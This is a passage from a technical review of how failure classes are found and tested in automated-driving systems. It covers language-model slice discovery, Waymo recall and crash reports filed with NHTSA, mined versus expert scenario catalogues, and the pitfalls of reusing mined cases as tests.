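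To measure success, three researchers at Apple defined 42 slices from the errors of several detectors and a segmentation model. Annotators spent 1,500 hours finding the objects that belonged to each. For an average slice in the detection part, 73% of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest belonged to it, against 63% for the best competing method. GH-ESD reached 62% with only the language model's own list of difficulties and 21% with only the candidates from the data. Most of the success therefore came from the language model's prior knowledge of difficult images.

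The benchmark limits what that result shows. The difficulties the language model proposes are probably similar to those the researchers chose, such as occlusion and lookalikes. The team also replaced the models' output with the correct answer for every object outside the 42 slices, so the data contain no errors that the researchers had not described. A method that found a real failure class missing from their list would get no credit for it, just as clustering got none for a new type of junction encounter.

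In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), software suggests errors that probably belong together, and an annotator confirms or rejects each suggestion. For some groups of errors, called slices, the method needed only 2–10% of the available labels. But the task was to recognise toxic comments, and nobody has shown the same reduction in labelling for driving video.

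The clearest measured benefit comes from a simulated robot in an office. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) used a vision-language model to write a probable cause for each of the robot's collisions and a language model to sort the causes into groups. The groups included thin protruding objects, blank walls and narrow gaps. The researchers then collected 40,000 more training samples around such places, and the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples spread evenly over the office lowered it only to 34%.

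The method was also tested on 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses. The videos showed human drivers because no public log of automated vehicles' failures was available. The resulting groups closely resembled the pre-crash types that the Volpe Center had derived from police reports. This is a reassuring check on the method, but the match is to be expected for human crashes, and the language models had probably learned about crash types in training.

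### Failures that nobody notices or names

All of these methods can sort only failures that something has already marked as failures. A detector's errors are found by comparing its output with labels, and at fleet scale those labels often come from a larger model that runs offline. Errors that both models share go unnoticed, just as when a camera and a radar miss the same trailer. The offline model's errors can also make correct detections look wrong. If it misses 30 pedestrians whom the detector found, those 30 are counted as the detector's errors, and training teaches the detector to ignore them.

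Scenario boosting is meant to be robust to wrong labels, and it is if the errors are random. But if the offline model regularly misses people in long cloaks, the labels are wrong in most variations of the scene. Averaging does not correct them, so the detector's correct outputs look like a reproducible failure.

The choice of data to search for failures also matters. Meteor starts from errors in the training set, but a large network can memorize many of its training examples, so a case it would get wrong on the road may show no error in that set. Johnson and colleagues avoided this problem by running their algorithms on images that the detector had not trained on.

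The usual remedy for unnoticed failures is a second judgement that doesn't depend on the first. People can label a random sample of clips, including clips with no recorded error. Drivers' takeovers and disagreements between sensors can supply further cases. Some companies use a separate model. Besides its Critic, Waymo describes an independent AI system on the vehicle that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. If such a check blocks a path, engineers have a failure to study even though nothing happened on the road. But the check can share the driving software's blind spots.

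Once a failure is found, it needs a description. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name. A planner might brake late only when its own speed is 22 to 25 m/s and the car ahead slows at 2 to 3 m/s². The failure would recur every time those conditions were met, but a video description would not distinguish these cases from ordinary braking. The agent would probably propose a scenario like "late braking behind slowing traffic", find that its average loss is close to normal, and dismiss a real failure class as bad luck.

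Vision-language models also fail on things that are visible. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) separates two reasons why such a model can't answer a simple question about a driving image. Either the information is missing from the model's last layer, or it is there and the model fails to connect it with the right words. In many cases, a small classifier trained on the model's internal values answered correctly when the model did not. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) reports that standard benchmarks leave whole categories of such failures untested, so engineers can't assume they know where the indexing model is weak. If the indexing model overlooks a trailing tow rope in every clip, searching its descriptions won't find one.

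Engineers can reduce this dependence on words by clustering the errors in an embedding, or by measured values such as speeds and gaps, before asking for names. They can also keep the failures that fit no class. Gupta and colleagues mark such cases as outliers, and a person reading them may recognise a pattern that the model had no phrase for.

### When a mined case can no longer serve as a test

Engineers can use a failure class for both training and testing, but they need different clips for each. Suppose they find 400 clips of pedestrians whose legs are hidden, and the detector succeeds on 60% of them. After they train it on all 400, it succeeds on 98%. The detector may have learned to recognise such pedestrians in general, or it may have memorised these clips, and engineers can only find out which by testing it on clips it has not trained on.

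Engineers need to divide the recordings by place and date before anyone searches them. Setting aside every fifth clip is not enough, because clips from the same drive can show the same person on the same street. Three parts work better than two, with one for finding failure classes, one for supplying matching training examples and one left untouched until the end. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did something similar to improve a bicycle detector. Using their benchmark, they found that it did poorly on bicycles partly hidden by a person, then searched a separate training set for matching images and gave those more weight. Average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on all bicycle images.

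The untouched part also protects against picking a class whose failure rate is high only by chance. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 proposed causes on 50 clips each, and the true failure rate is 10% in every group. The worst group will typically show about 13 failures, or 26%, by chance. If the engineers retrain the model and draw 50 new clips of that kind, they will probably see about five failures and believe they have fixed something, even if retraining changed nothing. They need to measure the old and new models on the same fresh clips. A method that always looks for the worst group, as scenario boosting does, is particularly prone to this error.

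Reserving clips for testing leaves fewer for training, which is a problem for rare classes. If a fifth of the 400 clips are reserved and a detector passes all 80, the result indicates a failure rate below about 3/80, or 4%, by the same rule as for deaths per mile. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 independent clips, all passed, and therefore a class of 1,500 at the same split. Synthetic video can supply the missing training examples, but it is a poor substitute for real clips in the test. If one generator produces both sets, the detector can pass by relying on artefacts that both sets share, such as the way the generator draws the edge of a bonnet. It is safer to train on generated clips and keep the scarce real ones for testing.

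The cleanest test uses clips recorded after the engineers have frozen the model's parameters, because the model can't have trained on them. A trigger on the vehicles can collect these new clips of the class. It should fire on the situation, such as a person whose legs are hidden, and not on the old model's errors, because almost any new model would look better on a set made up of those errors. The engineers also have to rerun the tests that the old model passed. In CorrectAD's last round, four of the planner's 14 remaining failures were in scenes that it had handled correctly one round earlier.

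## What do recalls and crash reports show about missing scenarios?

A company can keep its failure classes private, but US law requires it to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if the defect is in software and the company owns every affected car. NHTSA publishes these reports, which describe the defect, how the company learned of it and what it changed. Waymo has filed at least eight since February 2024. Readers can use the reports as an outside check on both expert and mined catalogues by asking whether an expert would have listed the situation, whether the fleet had probably recorded it before, and what revealed it.

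### A towed pickup and a utility pole

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards while improperly driving straight along a central turning lane. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned sharply, so it travelled at a constant slant and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo came up from behind, wrongly predicted the pickup's movement and hit it. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

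In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, Waymo called an encounter with a towed vehicle traveling at a slant "exceptionally rare". That is plausible, but Waymo's cars crashed in both encounters the report describes. An expert might list a vehicle under tow, though probably not one that travels at a slant. A database query for vehicles that steadily point away from their direction of travel would find every recorded example, but someone has to think of that query first. In this case, the idea came from the collisions.

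The utility pole was a much more ordinary object. On 21 May 2024, also in Phoenix, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in an alley and hit a wooden pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, such a collision required four conditions at once:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
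2. The perception software gave the pole a low damage score, presumably an estimate of the harm from hitting it.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

A fleet passes many poles, so its logs probably contained many cases that met some of these conditions. Suppose cars pass 10 million poles, one in 1,000 has no mapped edge, one in 1,000 gets a low damage score and one in 100 is in the car's path. If these conditions are independent and the fourth always holds, the expected number of collisions is 0.1. But the logs would contain about 10,000 poles with a low damage score, about 10 of which also have no mapped edge. If the logs included the software's internal outputs, engineers could have found the fault before any car hit a pole by searching for solid objects with low damage scores.

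### Barriers, floodwater and closed lanes

NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in May 2024, partly because its cars had hit gates and chains across the road. It cited seven of these collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more. None caused an injury. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo stated that its internal processes had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement and that updates were in progress. The release that became the remedy is dated 7 November 2024, 23 months after the first cited collision. For at least part of that time, Waymo's cars were still hitting barriers after the company had identified the problem.

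The flooded-road recall also concerns a known hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day by restricting driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This became the interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles, which would avoid the scenario until engineers had a permanent fix.

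Waymo took longer to deal with freeway roadworks. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Treating "construction zone" as one category would hide at least two different problems, missing a closure and choosing badly between hazards.

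The 13 events happened on only three days, probably because several cars running the same software encountered the same closure. They are therefore weaker evidence of how often the software fails in roadworks than 13 independent events would be.

Waymo updated its software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

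WOD-E2E, Waymo's 2025 set of rare clips, already had a construction category. Its search criteria also included uniformed people directing traffic, the subject of the other recall that Waymo filed in November 2026. In that case, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a car followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo's engineers had named and searched for both situations about a year before the recalls, though WOD-E2E is a research dataset and may not match the company's release tests.

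### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why some of its cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. The software had features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it off to clear the road.

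The older features had not caused this behaviour before, so a test from July would not have revealed it. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September and dates the first known event to 22 September. Its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so the fault appeared within roughly two million miles. The cars drove about 12 million more miles before Waymo began to install the fix on 5 November.

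Waymo and outsiders give different accounts of the discovery. Waymo says its field monitoring found the first event, and that its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped buses, which implies that Waymo was already counting such events. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a press report that a car in Atlanta had driven around a bus while children were getting off, also on 22 September. This may be the same event that Waymo's monitoring found. The school district in Austin documented 19 cases of its own. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at pick-up times, as the district had requested.

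Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes one case from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it.

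On the road, this looks like the failure from the autumn, but a person's wrong answer caused it. If engineers replayed the recording with the right answer, the car would presumably wait and pass the test. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

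### Would anyone have listed these situations?

The two middle columns below are judgements, because the recall reports do not address either question.

| Case | Would an expert have listed it? | Had the fleet probably recorded it before? | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed at a slant | Towing yes, this arrangement probably not | Probably not | Two collisions with the same pickup |
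| Utility pole in an alley | Yes, as a fixed obstacle | Poles yes, all four conditions perhaps not | One collision |
| Gates and chains | Yes | Yes | Collisions and, by its own account, Waymo's internal processes |
| Stopped school bus | Yes, traffic law covers it | Buses yes, the fault only after the August release | Field monitoring, the press and a school district |
| Flooded fast road | Yes | Probably, depending on the weather in its cities | One car that drove on |
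| Freeway roadworks | Yes | Yes | 13 entries into closed zones |

Only the towed pickup is a good candidate for a category that nobody had written down. In the other five cases, a category existed or was easy to think of, but it included both situations that the software handled and situations that it did not. The difference between them was often inside the software, such as a damage score or a conclusion about being in the way.

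Waymo's internal catalogue isn't public, so outsiders can't tell at which step it fell short. Engineers may never have listed a pole inside the road boundary, they may have listed it but not tested it, or they may have tested a pole to which the software happened to give a normal damage score. Even a reasonable school bus test could have missed the fault if it ended once the car stopped, because the fault appeared only while the car waited. The gate and chain cases suggest another possibility, that a company knows its cars fail in some situation but keeps them in service because it judges the risk to be low.

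Recalls are also a biased sample because they leave out a catalogue's successes, the faults that engineers catch in simulation and fix before release. Suppose a system has 1,000 faults in listed situations, of which testing catches 980, and five in unlisted situations, of which testing catches none. Of the 25 faults that reach the road, 20, or 80%, involve listed situations, even though testing caught 98% of the faults in those situations. Recalls therefore can't show that listing situations is useless, but they do show that a longer list alone would not have prevented most of the failures behind them.

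### What crash reports add

Crash reports cover more events than recalls do, including many in which the automated vehicle did nothing illegal. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) covers 168 crashes that companies reported to California between 2015 and 2019. In each, the vehicle was driving itself until the collision or until a test driver took over shortly before it.

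The researchers turned each written account into a short sequence of coded events, such as "AV stops" or "other vehicle passes on the right". The distance between two crashes was the number of events they had to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. For example, "stop, other passes on the right, contact" and "stop, accelerate, other passes on the right, contact" differ by one event. An algorithm then used these distances to sort the crashes into seven groups.

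Another road user hit the automated vehicle in 92% of the sequences, and in 40% this happened after the automated vehicle had stopped. The collision came right after the vehicle had started to move in another 21%, and right after it had begun to slow down in 19%. Rear-end collisions made up 62% of the crashes. Song and colleagues suggest that the vehicles may have violated other drivers' expectations.

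The expert typology based on human crashes also contains "lead vehicle stopped", but a developer using that entry will probably test whether the automated vehicle brakes in time behind a stopped car. In most of the California crashes, the automated vehicle was the stopped car and another vehicle hit it from behind. To test for these crashes, engineers would need to simulate a following driver who reacts late, and judge whether the automated vehicle stopped when a human driver would not have.

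Test drivers took over in 41 of the 168 crashes. Song and colleagues attribute none of these takeovers to a fault in perception, hardware or software, although three followed an unwanted movement by the vehicle, which others might count as a fault. But most of the takeovers that companies reported in the same period involved an error by the system. Drivers may usually have stepped in before such an error led to a crash. If so, crash reports from supervised testing would leave out many of the software's mistakes.

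The coding also limits what can be learned from these data. The sequences average 2.8 events, and running a red light has the same code as running a stop sign. The coding would omit a slanted pickup or a low damage score even if the company had mentioned it.

Driverless fleets have since produced enough data to compare crash rates by type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, all at Waymo, 2025) found that the rate of injury-reported collisions between vehicles at junctions was 96% below the human benchmark. This supports the view that the cars handle the situations that most often injure people in human traffic. Crash rates provide little evidence about unusual failures, because they count only crashes, and Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed freeway lanes.

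A crash can also prompt an investigation when it involves a scenario that experts would already list. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the company's mandatory crash report led NHTSA to open *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Any expert would list a child near a school as a scenario. Investigators have to find out what the car detected and when, and whether it drove slowly enough for a school area.

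### Waymo's mixed-source test set

Waymo publishes the method behind one of its test sets, but not the scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company selects situations from human crash data, its own testing, and experts' knowledge of the vehicle and its operational design domain (ODD). The tests run in simulation, and some are built from recordings made on roads or test tracks. Engineers compare the software's results with those of a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are on the conflict.

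The company argues that repeated searching and more than ten years of road testing make this database converge on a representative set of scenarios for a given ODD. The claim applies only to the conflicts the tests cover, those that another road user starts and that require urgent evasive action, such as a car pulling out in front of the vehicle.

None of the six recall cases clearly fits that description. Poles, gates, floodwater and cones do not start conflicts, and the school bus was standing still. The closest match, the towed pickup, was moving steadily along the road. Combining crash data, fleet logs and expert judgement can make a catalogue more complete, but only within the scope its makers chose. Waymo also runs other kinds of tests, so the collision-avoidance set alone can't show whether anyone had tested these cases.

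### Returning failures to a shared catalogue

Regulators in Europe want failures on the road to improve the tests that later vehicles must pass. De Gelder and colleagues describe a UN framework for approving automated vehicles that combines several kinds of evidence, including simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after release. Manufacturers report safety-relevant events from this monitoring to the authorities, who can add new scenarios to a common catalogue. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also requires manufacturers to report such events after approval.

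This could help most with cases like the towed pickup. One company's collision would become a test for every other company, whose fleets might not encounter a slanted pickup for years. It would help less when the problem is specific to one system. If an authority added a wooden pole in an alley to the catalogue, another manufacturer's car would probably avoid the pole, since the car's software may have no damage score. That car might instead have trouble with a glass door or a hanging cable.

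Such reports are also more useful when they are detailed. Waymo's recall report on the towed pickup describes the position of the vehicles but gives no speeds, distances or angles, so an engineer elsewhere would have to guess them to build a test. Sensor recordings would supply these values, but they would also show competitors some of the company's technology.

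## Do mined catalogues track the failures of learned systems better than expert ones?

An authority that adds one company's failure to a shared catalogue assumes that the same situation will be difficult for other systems. Engineers who test a learned system against crash types and traffic rules assume that these will reveal its failures. Either assumption may be wrong, because a learned system's weaknesses depend on its training. No published driving study seems to have compared mined and expert catalogues directly, so the evidence comes from experiments that each cover part of the question.

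### A test for tracking

A catalogue tracks a system's failures if, on driving data not used to build the catalogue, the failures fall within its categories and the failure rate differs sharply between categories. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A catalogue with the single entry "driving" contains every failure but doesn't help an engineer find them. A catalogue with one entry for each past failure has failure rates of 0% and 100%, but the next failure will match none of its entries. Engineers must also be able to sort a recording without running the system, because otherwise "clips on which the system fails" would be a perfect category.

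In a hypothetical example, a system fails on 100 of 10,000 clips. An expert catalogue divides the clips into ten categories of 1,000, and the category with the most failures has 15. A mined class, such as pedestrians whose legs are hidden, matches 200 clips.

| 200 clips from | Failures | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mined class | 60 | 30% | 60% |
| The worst expert category | 3 | 1.5% | 3% |
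| The whole log, at random | 2 | 1% | 2% |

An engineer who reviews only the mined class sees 60 of the 100 failures. To find as many in randomly chosen clips, the engineer would have to review about 6,000.

Such a table can mislead because a mined class always looks good on the failures that produced it. Engineers should therefore derive the classes from one half of the clips and score them on the other. Each half has 5,000 clips and about 50 failures. If a class matches 100 clips in the second half and the system fails on about 30 of them, the class describes a real weakness. If the system fails on only one, the engineers probably grouped unrelated failures.

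Splitting the clips by date is stricter still. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a classifier that predicts which recorded segments will lead to a realistic collision or close call in simulation. It was trained on 145,000 trajectories, and people had identified such an event in 5,600 of them. The training data was at least three months older than the data in the experiments.

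Some categories will also look bad by chance. If engineers assign the 10,000 clips to ten groups at random, the worst group will contain 15 or more failures about half of the time. The worst expert category in the example is therefore no better than a random group. The worst failure rate also tends to rise with the number of categories. With 50 random groups of 200 clips, the worst typically contains about six failures, a rate of 3%. A fair comparison gives both catalogues the same number of categories, of similar size.

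The two catalogues should also draw on the same information. Mining starts from the system's failures, while experts usually write their lists without seeing any, so if the mined catalogue does better, the advantage may come from knowing the failures rather than from the mining. Engineers could check this by letting experts revise their list after seeing the failures from the first half, before scoring.

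Few studies apply such controls. According to Johnson and colleagues, most earlier human evaluations of slice discovery tools did not check whether the model did worse on the groups described. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats a discovered group as a hypothesis and tests it by collecting every example that fits the description, including those the model got right.

### A taxonomy that matches the experts' list

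The closest study to a direct comparison is Gupta and colleagues' work on failure taxonomies. A vision-language model inferred a cause for each failure, and a language model, o4-mini, grouped the causes. To make the groups depend less on prompt wording, o4-mini grouped all the causes several times, using a differently worded prompt each time, and merged the results into one taxonomy.

The researchers had an expert taxonomy for only one of their three test cases, RoboFail, a dataset of robots failing at kitchen tasks. It contains 100 simulated videos and 30 real ones, and experts have defined eight failure modes for it. A language model scored how similar each discovered category was to each expert mode, from 0 to 1. In the table, precision is the average of each discovered category's best score, and coverage is the average of each expert mode's best score. The baseline, BERTopic, is a standard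 tool for sorting texts by topic.

| Method | Precision | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.785 | 0.625 | 0.696 |
| BERTopic with descriptions by a language model | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| New method, average of single runs | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| New method, merged runs | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

A single run did slightly worse overall than the stronger version of BERTopic, so the advantage came from merging runs. The judging was also not fully independent, because o4-mini both built the taxonomy and served as the judge. The explanations for the categories were less reliable than the categories. The judge rated 76% of them as agreeing with the experts' explanations in simulation, but only 57% for the real robot.

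Every score in the table measures agreement with experts, so the method can at best match them, and finding a real ninth mode would have lowered its precision. The evaluation of clustered traffic encounters is circular in the same way.

For driving, Gupta and colleagues had only the 1,500 Nexar dashcam videos of human drivers. Their taxonomy included common crash types and rarer ones, such as poor visibility and static obstacles. They compared it with the Volpe Center's pre-crash types by reading the two lists, and reported a close match but no score. That match doesn't show where a learned system fails, and agreement with an expert list can't show that the mined taxonomy is better.

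Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether the categories track failures, because it used new videos. The researchers asked a vision-language model to warn of coming crashes in driving videos, with or without the discovered categories in its instructions. The categories raised the F-score from 54.1 to 71.4 on 200 videos from the same dataset, and from 69.6 to 77.9 on 200 videos from a different crash dataset. Warnings also came earlier, 0.61 seconds ahead on average instead of 0.47.

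This is good evidence that a list of failure types helps to predict crashes, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment with the Volpe types in the instructions. Doing so would have compared a mined list with an expert one, though still only for human drivers. Similarly, extra training data from places in the discovered categories lowered the office robot's failure rate more than evenly spread data did, but nobody tried data from places that an expert would have chosen.

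### The worst scenarios within each expert type

Expert categories can separate a learned planner's good and bad results quite well. Val14, a common test set from the nuPlan dataset, has 1,118 scenarios from the 14 types in the public competition. *Rethinking Closed-loop Planning Framework for Imitation-based Model Integrating Prediction and Planning* (2024) reports scores for each type, out of 100. One version of its planner averaged 83.0, with a high of 96.9 when stationary in traffic and a low of 65.2 when passing a pick-up and drop-off zone. It scored 67.5 when waiting for a pedestrian to cross.

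A planner can lose points without failing, since the score also includes comfort and progress. Standing still would also be easier for most planners than driving past a casino entrance full of taxis. Scores by scenario type therefore show which situations are difficult, but not which clips within a type this planner handles badly.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, searched for such clips with PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that generates several paths around the centre of the lane, simulates each and chooses the best. PDM-Closed and a hybrid version with a learned component had recently won the nuPlan competition. The team ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each of the 14 types and kept the 20 lowest-scoring scenarios of each type as a test set called Test14-hard. For comparison, they drew 20 scenarios of each type at random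 to form Test14-random.

They then ran ten planners on both sets. In recorded traffic, the other vehicles repeat their original movements. In reactive traffic, they follow a simple model that makes them brake for vehicles ahead.

| Planner | Recorded traffic, random | Recorded traffic, hard | Reactive traffic, random | Reactive traffic, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human's path | 94.0 | 86.0 | 75.9 | 68.8 |
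| IDM (rules) | 70.4 | 56.2 | 72.4 | 62.3 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 90.1 | 65.1 | 91.6 | 75.2 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 90.2 | 66.0 | 91.6 | 75.8 |
| GameFormer (learning and rules) | 80.8 | 66.6 | 79.3 | 68.8 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 69.7 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 52.2 |
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 63.3 | 51.5 | 61.0 | 49.1 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 56.0 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 39.6 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 52.8 | 33.5 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
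| PlanTF (learned) | 86.5 | 72.7 | 80.6 | 61.7 |

Every planner scored lower on the hard set, including those not used to select it. Even replaying the human driver's path lost 7 to 8 points, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the simulator and the scoring. In recorded traffic, PDM-Closed, which was used to select the set, lost 25 points, while the seven planners that don't contain it lost 15 on average. In reactive traffic, the losses were 16 and 14 points, so the hard set was almost as hard for the others as for PDM-Closed.

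Cheng and colleagues, who developed PlanTF, note that it has the highest score on the hard set in recorded traffic. They infer that rule-based planners struggle in rare situations and that PlanTF generalizes better. The comparison is unfair because they selected the hard set with PDM-Closed. Suppose two planners each fail on 10 of 100 scenarios, independently of each other. The 20 worst scenarios for planner A include all 10 of its failures but on average only two of planner B's, so B appears to fail one-fifth as often. Had the team selected the scenarios with PlanTF, PDM-Closed might have scored higher.

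Test14-hard also isn't a catalogue, because its scenarios share no description beyond their expert type. An engineer has to run PDM-Closed to tell whether a new recording belongs in it. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (September 2026) still used the set. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's simple traffic with more realistic reactive vehicles and found that the ranking of planners changed more on Test14-hard than on the random set. Which planner appears to fail therefore also depends on how the simulated drivers behave.

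### What a search for low scores returns

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) ran PDM-Closed on Val14 and examined its low scores by hand. The planner scored below 60 in 51 scenarios.

| Cause of the low score | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The simulation started the vehicle off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
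| An object suddenly appeared because of noisy data | 7 |
| Simulated vehicles drove unrealistically, for example through a red light | 8 |
| The planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| Collision with a pedestrian who could not react | 6 |
| Collision at a merge with a vehicle that ignored the neighbouring lane | 4 |

In 28 of the 51 cases (55%), the simulation caused the low score. The ten collisions in the last two rows also depended partly on simulated road users that couldn't respond. A failure search over simulated drives finds faults in the simulator as readily as faults in the planner, and an automated tool might group them into neat, named classes. Takeovers on real roads avoid this problem, but it returns when engineers replay the logs in simulation.

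Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan, a set of 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types. They added parked cars, roadworks, jaywalkers and crashed vehicles to nuPlan recordings, or changed the route so that the vehicle had to change lanes. PDM-Closed scored 92 on Val14 but 42 on interPlan, and the learned planner GameFormer fell from 75 to 11. At the accident sites, seven of the eight planners scored 0.

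These results show that experts can write scenarios in which planners that do well on recorded data fail. But the team knew in advance that PDM-Closed can't make a lane change and designed three of the eight types to require one, so they used knowledge of a system's weakness, as failure mining does. The results also depend on the scoring. PDM-Closed stopped in front of the crashed vehicles without hitting them, but scored 0 because it didn't get past.

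### Is a recorded drive a good test for the next system?

Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme*. They argue that replaying recorded drives as tests is essentially random testing. In their view, one test is better than another only if engineers have a reason to expect it to reveal a fault. Programmers, for instance, try the largest and smallest values a variable can take because software often fails at these limits. A recorded drive selected without regard to the system gives engineers no such reason.

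Pretschner and colleagues give the example of a lane-change assistant that pulls in too close behind another vehicle. The developers make it more cautious and replay the recording of the incident. The assistant now stays in its lane, so the recording no longer tests how much distance it keeps when changing lanes. The recording could still test whether the assistant is right to stay in its lane, but Pretschner and colleagues argue that any other recording without a lane change would do this equally well, so this one is no better a test than a random drive.

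They conclude that engineers need new test cases whenever the relevant behaviour changes. Engineers should start from a scenario type, such as a lane change on a motorway, and let a search program vary its parameters in simulation until the gap to another vehicle is as small as possible. A test found this way is useful even if the system passes, because it brings the system close to its limit.

The argument is convincing for a fixed set of recordings that engineers choose without running the system. Failure-based mining is different, because the failure supplies the reason to expect a fault. When Mobileye's Meteor proposes that a detector misses people whose legs are hidden, it checks that hypothesis by running the detector on further clips. A failure class also describes a type of situation rather than a single recording, so engineers can find new clips that match it or vary its parameters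 in simulation, as Pretschner and colleagues do with a scenario type.

Test14-hard also suggests that reused recordings are not entirely random. Its scenarios were selected because one planner scored low on them, and they were harder than random ones for every other planner in the table. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022) relies on difficulty being shared between planners in this way. It simulated several planners under development on recorded segments and trained a model to predict which segments would lead to a collision or near miss. The training set had 5,600 segments with such an outcome and 80,000 without. It then used the predictions to choose training data for a substantially different planner.

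Newer experiments show that much of the difficulty is specific to each learned planner. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) presents a method that generates dangerous scenes aimed at a particular planner. Fine-tuning on 50 such scenes cut the collision rate in simulation from 28.0% to 12.2% for the planner SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. The researchers also tested transfer between planners and found that the gain came from targeting the specific one. The scenes were generated for training, not mined from logs, so the result supports the objection only indirectly.

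*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports failure rates for two learned planners on the same generated scenarios, in which another vehicle brakes and the planner has to brake in time. Flow Planner failed on 58% of them and Diffusion Planner on 15%, compared with 9% and 2% on the original scenarios from which they were generated. Both planners failed more than six times as often on the generated scenarios, but Flow Planner's failure rate there was almost four times Diffusion Planner's. A scenario category can therefore identify situations that are hard for several systems without predicting how often each will fail.

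### What an update does to failure classes

Pretschner and colleagues also ask whether a failure class survives retraining. In machine learning, a "negative flip" is an example that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the fraction of all examples that are negative flips.

When a driving system rarely fails, its negative flip rate can be small even if many of its remaining failures are new. Suppose the old version fails on 100 of 10,000 clips and the new one fails on 80, including 30 that the old version handled correctly. Total failures have fallen by a fifth, and the negative flip rate is only 30/10,000, or 0.3%. But those 30 clips make up 37.5% of the new version's failures, and a catalogue mined from the old version's failures could not have included them.

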